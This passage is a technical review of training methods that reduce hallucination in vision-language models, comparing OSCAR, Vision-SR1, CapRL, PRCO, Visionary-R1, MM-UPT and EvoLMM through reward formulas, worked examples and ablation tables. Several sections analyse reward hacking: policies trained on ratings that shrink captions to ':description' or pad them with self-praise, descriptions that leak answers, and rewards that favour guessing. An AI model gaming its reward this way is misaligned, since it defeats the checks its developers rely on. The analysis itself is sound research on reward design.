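*ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the mismatch. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,647 detailed captions written by people. The share of the model's claims that were true fell from 68.3% to 57.1%, while its coverage of image details hardly changed (57.9% to 58.0%). They then replaced the human captions with ones the model had written for the same images, guided by notes on its usual errors and omissions. This raised the share of true claims to 69.9% and coverage to 63.5%. Detailed captions are therefore not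 harmful in themselves, and captions written by people can cause harm as well as those from AI teachers. A more direct test would be to shorten the teacher's captions to the student's usual length before training.

These results concern stronger models used as writers, not as judges. In *RLAIF-V*, using a stronger model only to judge the policy's own responses reduced hallucination considerably.

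### Searching for good captions

OSCAR trains the policy on captions that the policy writes itself. The captions are built one sentence at a time with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. The search tries out continuations and uses their results to revise its estimates of earlier choices.

1. Starting from an empty caption, the search repeatedly moves to the next sentence a with the highest value of

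   Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the sentence's estimated value and p(a) is its probability under the policy, adjusted for length. N counts the visits to the current point in the tree, N(a) counts the visits to the sentence, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term favours likely sentences that the search has rarely tried.
2. At the end of a branch, the policy samples several candidates for the next sentence, and the search drops near-duplicates.
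3. The policy receives the image, one candidate, and the question of whether the sentence mentions objects that aren't in the image. The probability it gives to "No" is the sentence's reward.
4. The policy then completes the caption. If the caption fails a check for invented objects, called the gate, its reward is 0. If it passes, its reward is a quality rating from 0 to 10, divided by 10. The rating covers logical consistency, fluency and redundancy.
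5. The sum of the two rewards is the candidate's value. The search uses it to update the estimates for all the sentences that led to the candidate.

Suppose again that a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn, with no frisbee or bench. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| First sentence | Probability of "No" | Full caption | Gated reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog leaps to catch a frisbee." | 0.30 | Fails because of the frisbee | 0 | 0.30 |
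| "Two dogs stand on a lawn." | 0.85 | Passes, rated 8 | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| "Two dogs enjoy a day at the park." | 0.90 | Fails because a later sentence adds a bench | 0 | 0.90 |

The sentence about the park contains no invented object, but it leads the policy to add one. A method that scored each sentence separately would rank it above the plainer sentence about the lawn.

The best and worst complete captions in the tree become a preference pair. At each step along the best caption, OSCAR also pairs the chosen sentence with its worst alternative if their estimated values differ by at least 0.05. The responses in such a pair share all text before that sentence, so the pair shows fairly precisely where the worse response went wrong. OSCAR trains with DPO for three rounds, collecting about 120,000 pairs per round, and the updated policy from each round writes the captions for the next.

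### The gate depends on human labels

The policy judges the individual sentences, but the gate relies on COCO's labels. As in CHAIR, a program compares the objects in the full caption with the labelled objects in the image. If the caption mentions even one object that isn't labelled, its reward drops to 0. OSCAR is therefore only partly self-judged, although the team presents it as an alternative to outside supervision.

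The labels can also outweigh the self-check. Suppose the policy wrongly gave the frisbee sentence 0.90 and the lawn sentence only 0.50. The lawn sentence would still have the higher total, 1.30 to 0.90, because only its caption passes the gate.

The gate applies essentially the same rule as CHAIR-S, the measure used for OSCAR's main result, so a drop in CHAIR-S is partly a direct effect of the reward. Like CHAIR, the gate doesn't detect omissions or check objects outside COCO's categories. The criteria for the quality rating don't include completeness either.

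| Measure | 7B, before | 7B, after three rounds | 13B, before | 13B, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S | 49.0% | 27.6% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| AMBER, captions with a hallucination | 31.2% | 17.2% | 30.3% | 8.0% |
| AMBER, mentioned objects that are invented | 7.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| AMBER, labelled objects mentioned | 49.6% | 45.7% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| POPE F1 | 85.87% | 86.22% | 86.67% | 87.26% |
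| MM-Vet (general ability) | 32.5 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 36.5 |

AMBER is the more independent test because its labels weren't used in the reward. Hallucination fell sharply there too, but the captions also mentioned fewer of the labelled objects, so part of the gain could come from captions that mention less. The same risk arose in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), where the method cut average caption length by half. OSCAR's results don't include caption length, but mentioning less can't account for most of the improvement, because the 7B model's coverage fell by about 8% of its starting value while the share of invented objects fell by about 41%.

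The small change on POPE suggests that OSCAR mainly helps the model use an existing ability when it writes. POPE's questions are similar to the self-check's, and the model was already fairly good at answering them. But accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose by 3.6 points for the 7B model and 4.5 for the 13B, so perception may also have improved somewhat.

### How much comes from the self-check

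The team trained the 7B model for one round with different parts of the method.

| Reward | Tree search | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | no | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Self-check | no | 46.7% | 13.8% |
| Self-check | yes | 45.6% | 13.5% |
| Gate and quality rating | yes | 44.0% | 12.6% |
| All of them | yes | 32.0% | 9.7% |

With tree search, the self-check alone lowered CHAIR-S by 3.4 points, and the gated reward alone lowered it by 5.0. Together they lowered it by 17.0, about twice the sum of the separate effects. A plausible reason is that a failed gate does not show which sentence contains the error, while the self-check scores each sentence but misses many errors. These appear to be single runs, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain.

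The paper credits tree search with the whole drop from 46.7% to 32.0%, but that comparison also adds the gated reward. With the self-check as the only reward, tree search lowered CHAIR-S by only 1.1 points. The DPO rounds may not be essential either. Simple fine-tuning on 10,000 captions selected by OSCAR lowered AMBER's hallucination rate to 15.4%, slightly below the 17.2% reached after three rounds of DPO. Fine-tuning on the same number of unselected captions changed almost nothing, so selection clearly matters.

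None of these runs replaces COCO's labels with the policy's own verdict on the whole caption, so they don't show how well OSCAR would work without labels. The run with only the self-check suggests a much smaller gain. However, the paper's self-rewarding baseline, which uses "the same hallucination detection reward" but a simpler search, reached 38.4%. The paper doesn't specify whether that reward included the gate.

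The self-check can do more than the 3.4-point gain suggests. Wang and Lai applied it while the model was writing, without changing the model's weights. Whenever LLaVA-1.5-7B named a new object, a separate prompt asked it to judge, without labels, whether the object was in the image. If the probability of "yes" was too low, a program went back and blocked the word. With a cutoff meant to reject 20% of the objects, CHAIR-S fell from 50.0% to 30.6%, and the captions lost 76 of 1,232 real objects.

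Each question in the 500-image measurement covered one object, but OSCAR's reward uses a harder question about a whole sentence, which may mention several. *RLAIF-V* got far better results from single claims than from whole responses, and Min, Kim and colleagues found that asking models to revise whole captions gained little or nothing. Asking about each object separately might therefore make OSCAR's self-check more useful. Blocking a word is also more direct than training a model to avoid it, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

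Wang and Lai also combined the questions with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The classifier was trained on unlabelled images, although labels helped to choose which layers it reads. The method in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) instead uses a separate verifier trained on more than 4,000 labelled object mentions. On AMBER, both methods kept LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage at about 50%, but 9.6% of captions contained a hallucination with Wang and Lai's method, compared with 19.1% with the separate verifier. Self-judgement can evidently compete with a trained verifier at judging whether a common object is present.

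### Filtering captions before self-training

A policy can also write its own training data and leave all the judging to others. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, have the policy answer multiple-choice questions in three parts: a caption, the reasoning and a conclusion. Ordinary self-training keeps every response with the right answer. Their method also checks the caption. It scores the caption's similarity to the image with the encoder FG-CLIP, and it compares the caption's meaning with the text that a separate program reads from the image. A caption must pass both thresholds, which depend on the share of the image covered by text, r:

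text threshold = maximum text threshold × r

image threshold = maximum image threshold × (1 − r)

A caption for a scanned page mainly has to match the text, while a caption for a photograph without text mainly has to match the scene.

Training has two stages. In the first, the policy learns to imitate responses with an accepted caption and a correct answer, then writes new responses for the next round. Each round starts from the original model. The second stage adds questions where the caption was accepted but the answer was wrong. The policy tries these again with its accepted caption in the prompt, and the method keeps the new reasoning if it leads to the correct answer.

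The table shows accuracy in two subject areas of M3CoT, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. STaR and R3V are self-training methods that don't check captions.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, language | LLaVA-1.5-7B, common sense | Qwen2-VL-7B, language | Qwen2-VL-7B, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answers | 45.5% | 57.6% | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 46.5% | 60.2% | 76.8% | 80.2% |
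| STaR | 48.8% | 65.0% | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| R3V | 50.2% | 65.5% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| With caption check | 64.9% | 72.7% | 78.7% | 82.4% |

The gains are large for LLaVA and much smaller for the stronger Qwen model. The language scores are all multiples of 1/211, which suggests that the test has 211 questions. If so, Qwen's lead over R3V on that test is four questions.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of the caption check separately. In the first stage, LLaVA scored 49.8% on language questions when they filtered responses only by answer, and 60.7% when they also filtered by caption. On common-sense questions, the caption check raised accuracy from 62.4% to 69.5%. This is good evidence that a correct answer alone is a poor guide to which responses a model should imitate.

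The check probably works more by keeping captions relevant than by detecting false details. Most images in the language questions are largely text, so a caption that leaves out the text is of little use for answering them. The text comparison alone already scored 61.1% on language questions, but it scored 60.4% on common-sense questions, well below the full method's 72.7%. OSCAR's gate, by contrast, would accept a caption that left out all the text.

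Three people judged 100 of LLaVA's captions, and Sharma and colleagues report that the automatic check agreed strongly with the majority. During training, the share of language questions with a rejected caption fell from 45.8% to 9.7%. This could happen because the captions improved, or because they merely matched the encoder and the extracted text more closely. The higher accuracy on test questions suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

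The team also had a stronger model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, write captions for the images where LLaVA's own captions failed. Adding these captions in a third stage raised accuracy on language questions only slightly, from 64.9% to 65.4%. When the team mixed all the examples together from the start instead of using stages, accuracy fell to 59.2% with the stronger model's captions and 57.3% without them. In this setting, the stronger model's captions helped little, but they didn't cause the harm that the OSCAR team observed.

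## Vision-SR1 and CapRL: answering from the description alone

A description can match an image well and still leave out a detail needed to answer a question. A more direct test is to hide the image and have a reader answer the question from the description. For the chart with sales of 40 in 2019 and 60 in 2020, a reader can work out the increase from "the bars reach 40 and 60" but not from "a chart of rising sales". Several teams reward a description when the reader answers correctly. This requires the right answer to each question, but not a list of the facts the description should contain.

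There is some evidence that a reader's success reflects the quality of the description. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes described the images in a set of about 39,000 questions, and a text-only reasoning model answered from the descriptions. It got 66.1% right with descriptions from the 3B model, 70.4% with the 7B, 75.1% with the 32B and 75.3% with the 72B. However, in this method the describing model also sees the question, and larger models are better at solving problems, so some of the increase may come from reasoning that ended up in the descriptions.

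### Two passes through one model

In Vision-SR1, the policy is its own reader. Li and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*. Each rollout takes two passes:

1. The policy receives the image and the question. It writes a description that should contain everything needed to answer, then its reasoning, then an answer. The answer reward is 1 if this answer matches the label.
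2. The policy receives the question and its own description, without the image. It reasons again and gives a second answer, which determines the visual reward:

visual reward = 1 if f(c, q) = a*, otherwise 0

Here c is the description, q is the question, f is the policy answering without the image, and a* is the labelled answer. Both rewards also include a small bonus for the right format. Because f cannot check the description against the image, only the label ties the reward to what the image shows. If the policy's own first answer replaced a*, the reward would only measure whether the policy's answers are consistent with each other.

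Adding the two rewards together would blur them. A right answer after a useless description and a wrong answer after a good description would both earn 1. Li and colleagues therefore compute a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and combine them only in the loss:

loss = −(1/2B) · Σ [ A_answer · log π(answer tokens) + A_visual · log π(visual tokens) ] + drift penalties

B is the number of rollouts, and each half of the loss has its own penalty for drifting from the earlier policy. The table shows what the two rewards would be in the chart example if the reader always subtracted correctly. It leaves out the format bonus.

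| Rollout | Reader's answer | Answer reward | Visual reward | Answer advantage | Visual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: both bars right, answer right | 20 | 1 | 1 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| C: both bars ten too high, answer right | 20 | 1 | 1 | +0.82 | +0.50 |
| D: 2020 bar read as 50, answer wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −2.00 |
| E: both bars right, answer wrong | 20 | 0 | 1 | −1.22 | +0.50 |

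The visual reward recognises the correct readings in E, which an answer-only reward treats as a failure. It doesn't detect the misreadings in C.

The second pass needs no extra GPUs, but in Li and colleagues' example it lengthens training from 10.5 to 13 hours, or by 24%. They also give the overhead as 10–15%.

### Which tokens the visual reward trains

The correct description in E benefits from its visual reward only if the description's tokens receive the visual advantage. Li and colleagues define the visual tokens as those of the second pass, where the description is part of the prompt and the policy writes only new reasoning and a new answer. Taken literally, this means the visual advantage trains the second-pass reasoning and answer. The description, written in the first pass, gets the answer advantage, which is −1.22 for E.

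Another sentence in the paper assigns the answer advantage to "all caption tokens" and the visual advantage to "all answer tokens". This fits the literal reading, but it is the reverse of what the method needs for its stated aim of giving the description a separate signal. That would require applying the visual advantage to the description's own tokens in the first pass.

The literal version would also discourage correct reasoning by the reader. In rollout D, the reader receives the values 40 and 50 and correctly answers 10, but this doesn't match the label, so the update makes the correct subtraction less likely. Over many such cases, the policy could learn to rely less on the description and more on the wording of the question, the shortcut that Vision-SR1 is meant to prevent. Miao and colleagues, who also use the policy as a reader, avoid this problem by comparing a reader's answers only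 with other answers based on the same description.

Results on text-only tests are consistent with the literal version. The 7B model trained with Vision-SR1 scored 56.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 70.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 53.4% and 68.2% for answer-only training. Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to the self-reward, which implicitly rewards reasoning from text. But the describer and the reader share the same weights, so training either one can change the other, and the test results can't show which tokens the team's code trained.

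### Gains over answer-only training

Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions from 24 datasets. The most useful comparison is with models trained on the same questions with an answer-only reward. They also trained a version of each of the two Qwen models that writes a description first but gets no visual reward. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Description, but no visual reward | Vision-SR1 |
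|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | not tested | 49.5 |

Vision-SR1 gains 1.7, 1.5 and 3.5 points over answer-only training. The paper also compares its 7B model, which scores 52.2, with Vision-R1, an earlier answer-only model that scores 44.5. Vision-R1 was trained only on mathematics, so much of the 7.7-point difference probably comes from the training questions.

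Writing a description without a visual reward made little difference, raising the score by 0.5 points for the 3B model and lowering it by 0.4 for the 7B model. The full method scored 1.2 and 1.9 points higher than this version, respectively. These gains could come from the visual reward or from the separate advantages, because the version without the visual reward lacks both.

The 7B gain also depends heavily on VisNumBench, a test of judging numbers and quantities in images. Vision-SR1 scored 43.5 on it and the version without the visual reward scored 35.7, but answer-only training reached 43.0. On the other six benchmarks, the visual reward and separate advantages add only 0.8 points on average. VisNumBench also accounts for nearly half of MiMo's lead over answer-only training. These appear to be single runs, so one unusually low score can change the result considerably.

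An outside test gave mixed results. On the eight benchmarks that Miao and colleagues used, the 7B Vision-SR1 model averaged 44.9, slightly below the 45.5 of their own GRPO model. The 3B model averaged 38.8, slightly above the 38.0 of their GRPO model. The Vision-SR1 and GRPO models were trained on different questions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the visual reward.

Li and colleagues also tested for language shortcuts with ViLP, which pairs each question with some images where general knowledge gives the right answer and others where answering correctly requires looking at the image. Answer-only training raised the 7B Qwen model's score from 45.1 to 51.3, and Vision-SR1 raised it to 52.6, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary answer reward. Vision-SR1's advantage over answer-only training was much larger on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, where the scores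 were 44.2 and 31.1. For MiMo, the difference on that test was only 2.3 points.

### The Language Shortcut Rate

Li and colleagues introduced the Language Shortcut Rate to measure shortcuts directly. They gave each description and question to Gemini-2.5-Flash without the image. If Gemini couldn't reach the right answer, they counted the description as incorrect.

Language Shortcut Rate = responses with an incorrect description and a right answer / all responses

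Vision-SR1 reports that the self-reward lowers this rate on average, but the printed averages don't match the seven benchmark scores beside them. The last column of the table gives the actual means of those scores.

| Model | Lowest and highest of the seven rates | Printed average | Mean of the seven rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Vision-SR1 | 5.4% to 10.8% | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| 3B, no self-reward | 4.2% to 11.9% | 10.4% | 9.1% |
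| 7B, Vision-SR1 | 4.2% to 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 7B, no self-reward | 3.9% to 12.7% | 10.1% | 8.7% |

The 3B model improved by 0.7 points and the 7B model didn't improve. The 7B model's rate fell on three benchmarks, rose on three and stayed the same on one.

The rate is calculated over all responses, so a more accurate model has more correct answers that can count toward it. Dividing the mean rate by the model's average accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of correct answers that came with an inadequate description. For the 7B model, this share is about 17% with or without the self-reward. For the 3B model, it is 17% with the self-reward and 19% without.

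This lack of change is surprising because the visual reward tests almost the same thing as the metric, which is whether a reader can answer from the description. It may be partly because the visual advantage trained only the reader, as the paper's definition implies. Alternatively, the answer reward may have already taught the model to write adequate descriptions for most questions.

The metric is also an imperfect measure of shortcuts. If a description is true but incomplete, the policy may look at the image again while reasoning. Li and colleagues allow this, since they prompt the policy to reason from both the description and the image. The metric would count the response as a shortcut even though the model got the missing detail from the image. It would not count rollout C as a shortcut, because Gemini can reach the right answer from that rollout's false readings.

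### CapRL: a writer that doesn't know the question

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, use a separate model as the reader. The policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, describes an image without knowing what anyone will ask about it. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model, then answers multiple-choice questions from the description. The reward is the share of its answers that are right:

reward = right answers / questions asked

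A program shuffles the options each time because the reader tends to pick certain positions. Asking several times also makes the reward less noisy. The trained model averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with one answer per description, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes these questions and their answers, five per image, with no human labeling. A filter keeps a question only if Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually answers it correctly with the image and usually fails without it. This leaves about 75,000 images. The outside information therefore comes from a stronger model's reading of the image, and a wrong answer can pass the filter if the smaller model makes the same mistake.

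Because the policy isn't given the question, it can't tailor its description to one answer. The most reliable way to earn more reward is to cover anything a question might be about. This probably explains why CapRL needs so few questions per image. Training on 20,000 images with one question each raised the five-benchmark average from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three questions per image raised it only to 48.5.

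Xing and colleagues compared their reward with ratings by two models that see the image. To test the trained models, they had a text-only reader answer questions from eleven benchmarks using each model's captions.

| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reader's average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 39.9 |
| Ratings by UnifiedReward | 38.4 |
| Ratings by Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |
| CapRL | 48.3 |

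CapRL and the untrained 72B model both scored 48.3, so their captions were equally useful to the reader. The policies trained on ratings exploited their judges' length biases. UnifiedReward gave higher ratings to short captions, and the policy trained with it shortened its captions until it wrote only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave higher ratings to long ones, and its policy padded captions by repeatedly saying they were high quality.

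The test favours CapRL because it closely resembles the training reward, and its reader is a fine-tuned version of the model that provided that reward. Stronger evidence comes from using the captions to train other VLMs. Xing and colleagues used the CapRL model to write new captions for the images in two existing caption datasets, ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion. VLMs trained on the new captions averaged 58.7 and 59.9 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 56.7 and 57.1 for VLMs trained on the original captions. These VLMs saw the images when they answered, so the gains don't depend on a text-only reader.

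Ratings may work better with a stronger judge. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video and repeated the comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B. This time, training the policy on ratings by a Qwen3-VL judge clearly improved the captions, raising a reader's average score from 41.2 to 44.7. CapRL++ still did better, raising it to 47.5.

### False descriptions that earn the reward

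Neither the policy nor an outside model can detect a false statement about an image it can't see. Rollout C gets the full visual reward because its two errors cancel out. An invented detail also doesn't lower the reward if no question concerns it, as with the fact lists in Perception-R1.

The reward can even favour guessing over leaving something out. Suppose a question about the colour of a small frisbee has four options. If the caption doesn't mention the colour, the reader has a 25% chance of guessing it. If the policy can barely make out the frisbee but names the right colour 40% of the time, stating that guess raises the expected reward to 0.40, even though 60% of such statements are false. *RLAIF-V* counts rejected claims, which favours omission instead.

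Yang and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. CapRL++ made captions much more complete but hardly more accurate, and the video captions became less precise.

| Captions and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B: factuality | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B: coverage | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| Videos (Dream-1K), Qwen3-VL-4B: precision | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| Videos (Dream-1K), Qwen3-VL-4B: recall | 33.4 | 45.4 |
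| Objects in videos (CaReBench), Qwen3-VL-4B: precision | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| Objects in videos (CaReBench), Qwen3-VL-4B: recall | 29.9 | 54.8 |

Precision is roughly the share of a caption's content that matches a reference caption, and recall is the share of the reference that the caption covers. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to longer captions containing more slips and occasional hallucinations, and partly to their including true details that the references lack. Because of those true details, the drop in precision overstates the increase in errors. On the images, the untrained 72B model had lower coverage than the CapRL++ model (69.7) but higher factuality (83.8), so captions that let a reader answer correctly can still be less accurate.

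Longer captions also give the reader more material to find an answer in. In Yang and colleagues' training without a length term, captions kept growing until more than 30% of responses ran into the length limit. CapRL++ therefore adds a reward for staying within a token budget:

length reward = 1 up to 2,048 tokens, then falling in a straight line to 0 at 3,072

A caption of 2,560 tokens gets 0.5. With this term, caption length stabilized and the video scores stayed about the same. The penalty starts only after roughly 1,500 English words, so it prevents excessively long captions but doesn't discourage invented details in captions of normal length.

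A false or empty description can also earn the reward when general knowledge is enough to answer the question, as with the one about a black giraffe. CapRL filters out such questions. When Xing and colleagues trained on 20,000 examples with discarded questions, scores were 1.1% lower on average than when they trained on 20,000 with retained ones.

This is a small loss compared with the gain of nearly eight points from training on 20,000 images. One reason may be that leaking questions often waste training more than they distort it. When the reader answers correctly whatever the caption says, all the captions in a group score the same and the policy learns nothing from them. The test may also understate the damage, because the filter is strict and Xing and colleagues note that some discarded questions leaked only slightly. Science questions make up 30% of Vision-SR1's training set, and a reader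 could probably answer some of them from general knowledge.

### Answers written into the description

A policy that is given the question can write its answer in the description, such as "sales rose by 20", so that the reader only has to copy the number. The description then gets the visual reward even if the number was a lucky guess. If every description stated the policy's answer and the reader always copied it, the visual reward would equal the answer reward and add no information about perception.

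Vision-SR1 has no explicit safeguard against this kind of answer leakage. Its prompt asks for a description "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer" and doesn't forbid stating that answer. The Language Shortcut Rate wouldn't reveal leakage either, and would look better because of it, since Gemini could copy the answer as easily as the policy can. CapRL's test with leaking questions doesn't address this, because there the leak is in the question, which the policy never sees while writing.

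*Visionary-R1* has the same weakness. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with plain GRPO wrote short, uninformative reasoning that was enough for easy questions but not for harder ones, so they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 273,000 questions to write a caption before its reasoning. The caption reward is 1 if the language-model part of the policy answers correctly from the caption alone. Its weight is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the answer reward, which limits the incentive both to leak the answer and to describe the image well.

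Xia and colleagues report that Visionary-R1 outperformed GPT-4o on several benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' evaluation, it averaged 33.9, below the untrained model's 35.5. Different benchmarks, prompts and scoring could explain much of this conflict. Li and colleagues also describe Visionary-R1's reader as an external text-only model, but Xia and colleagues use part of the policy itself.

Miao and colleagues deal with leakage explicitly. In their method, PRCO, one policy plays two roles. As the observer, it sees the image and the question and writes a caption. As the solver, it answers from the caption. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, reads the question and caption and decides whether the caption gives the answer away. The observer's reward is

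r = (1 − leak(q, c)) · average correctness of the solver's answers

where leak(q, c) is 1 if the checker finds a leak and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solver answers eight times for each of two captions. With "the bars reach 40 and 60", it is right seven times, and the caption earns 0.875. With "sales rose by 20", it is right all eight times, but the caption earns 0 if the checker detects the leak.

Without the checker, the average score on eight benchmarks fell from 49.63 to 48.68. About four fifths of this drop comes from the mathematics benchmark WeMath, where the score fell from 50.3 to 44.2. On MathVerse and LogicVista, the model did slightly better without the checker. The ablation is modest evidence that leakage harms training. Benchmark scores don't measure how often the policy leaked answers.

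Sometimes the evidence for an answer is the answer itself. If the question is how high the 2020 bar is, a correct description has to include the answer, 60. A strict checker would give this description no reward, while a lenient one might miss real leaks. Questions that ask for a count or the text on a sign have the same problem, and they test perception most directly. CapRL avoids the problem by hiding the question from the policy, but the policy then has to write much longer captions to cover everything a question might ask.

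### True descriptions that the reader fails to use

A reader can also answer incorrectly from a perfect description. If the reader of rollout A subtracts wrongly, the visual reward is 0 even though the readings in the description are correct. Such errors matter less when the reader answers several times.

Vision-SR1 uses one second-pass answer to score each description, whereas PRCO averages eight. If a reader answers correctly 80% of the time from a good description and 20% of the time from a bad one, then with one answer each, the good description scores higher in only 64% of comparisons, the two tie in 32%, and the bad one scores higher in 4%. With eight answers each, the good description scores higher in more than 99%.

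Averaging doesn't help when the reader lacks the skill to use the evidence, and Miao and colleagues point out that useful evidence may then get a low reward. If a reader can't solve a type of geometry problem, it will fail with every accurate description of the diagram. Adding the missing solution step to the description would then raise the reward, so a weak reader increases the incentive to leak the answer. Layout and fine geometric detail are also hard to put into words.

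Miao and colleagues tested how well the reward tracks caption quality by having GPT-5.5 rate four captions for each of 200 training questions. GPT-5.5 saw the image and rated how informative and accurate each caption was. Within a question, the correlation between the reward's ranking and GPT-5.5's was 0.51, and the two agreed on the order of 73.5% of caption pairs, compared with about 50% for random ordering. This signal is noisy but can guide training over many updates. GPT-5.5's own ratings also contain errors.

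PRCO withholds the image from its solver for only the first 40 of 200 training steps. Withholding it throughout lowered the average score from 49.63 to 47.74, and providing it from the start lowered the score to 47.16. Miao and colleagues think that a solver with early access to the image learns to ignore the caption. Even after the first 40 steps, the solver may use the image to succeed despite a poor caption, which makes the reward a weaker measure of caption quality.

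Training the captions still helped. Updating the policy only on the solver's answers lowered the average by 1.4 points, to 48.19. On WeMath, the full method reduced perception errors by 39.2%, compared with 7.6% for GRPO. DAPO is a fairer baseline because PRCO largely adopts its training settings. It averaged 47.41, 2.2 points below PRCO. With the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, PRCO's advantage shrinks to 1.3 points (63.05 versus 61.79).

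### Does it matter who reads?

The table shows how the four methods differ.

| Method | Writer knows the question | Reader | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Vision-SR1 | yes | the policy, without the image | labelled answers |
| Xia and colleagues: Visionary-R1 | yes | the policy's language model | labelled answers |
| Miao and colleagues: PRCO | yes | the policy, with the image after step 40 | labelled answers and a leak checker |
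| Xing and colleagues: CapRL | no | a separate text-only model | a larger model's questions and answers |

A policy that checks its readings against the image may confirm its own mistakes. A self-reader is less risky because it calculates with the misread number without seeing the image, and the result usually disagrees with the label. An outside reader would do the same, so replacing the self-reader with one wouldn't make misreadings easier to detect.

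A policy that reads its own descriptions might also develop wording that only it can interpret, and an outside reader would give such descriptions no reward. Vision-SR1 shows no sign of this problem, since the 7B model's Language Shortcut Rate, which uses Gemini as the reader, was the same with and without the self-reward. A fixed outside reader also keeps the standard constant. When the policy is the reader, the visual reward can rise because the policy has become better at reasoning from text, even if its descriptions haven't improved.

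None of these studies compares a self-reader with an unrelated outside reader while keeping the policy, questions and training the same. In the closest test, another PRCO ablation, Miao and colleagues replaced the solver that scores the captions with a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which the policy started. The average fell from 49.63 to 48.22. They suggest that captions improve more when the feedback adapts as the solver changes. Because the fixed reader began as the same model, this result supports training the reader along with the policy, but it doesn't show whether a reader from another model family would do better or worse.

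## VISE: rewards without labels

The methods that hide the image from a reader still need a person or a larger model to write the correct answer to each question. Other teams train VLMs on questions without answers, or on images alone. Most of them reward a response for agreeing with the policy's other responses to the same question. In VISE, a program instead alters the image, and the policy earns reward if its predictions change accordingly.

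### Letting the policy vote

The simplest agreement reward is MM-UPT, which Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*. The policy answers each question several times, the most frequent answer replaces the missing label, and GRPO runs as usual:

reward = 1 if the answer matches the most frequent one, otherwise 0

Voting helps when the policy is more likely to be right than wrong. If it answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 84% of the time. At 30%, the majority is right 16% of the time, so most updates reinforce the wrong answer.

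Wei and colleagues observed both effects. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on standard sets of mathematics questions with images, but hid the answers. Training on the MMR1 set raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 49.5 to 53.2, the same score that GRPO reached with the real answers. Voting also did about as well as labels on GeoQA (52.0 with voting, 51.7 with labels), but it did worse on Geometry3K (51.2 with voting, 53.2 with labels). When they trained the model on ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions it rarely gets right, the average fell to 44.1.

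Voting can't correct an error that the policy makes every time. Suppose a photograph shows a dog with three legs, and the question is how many legs it has. The policy has learned that dogs have four legs, and it answers "four" in all five samples. The voted label is four, so every response gets the full reward. Because the rewards are all equal, GRPO gets no training signal from this group, and the error stays.

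The outcome is worse if one sample is based on a correct reading of the picture. The four "four" answers earn 1, while the single "three" earns 0. Their advantages are +0.5 and −2.0, so the update makes the only correct answer much less likely. A language shortcut is especially dangerous here because it tends to produce the same answer every time, while attempts to read a difficult image may produce several different ones.

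### Policies that write their own questions

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, dispense with the questions too. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a question about an unlabelled image. Another, the solver, answers it five times. The solver's reward rises gradually with agreement:

solver reward = (share of samples with the same answer)^0.7 × length factor

Leaving aside the length factor, which penalises long reasoning, an answer that all five samples share earns 1. An answer with four votes earns 0.86, and one with a single vote earns 0.32. The proposer earns most when the solver is moderately unsure:

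proposer reward = exp( −(H − 0.9)² / (2 · 0.35²) )

H is the entropy of the five answers, which is 0 when they all agree and about 1.6 when they all differ. The proposer receives a reward of 0.99 when the answers split three, one and one, but only 0.04 when all five agree.

In the dog example, the solver gets a reward of 1 each time it answers "four". EvoLMM compares rewards with a moving average from earlier questions instead of with the rest of the group, so the update can reinforce all five wrong answers. The proposer gets almost no reward for the question and should learn to avoid similar ones. But this steers it towards questions that the solver answers inconsistently, where the most common answer is less reliable.

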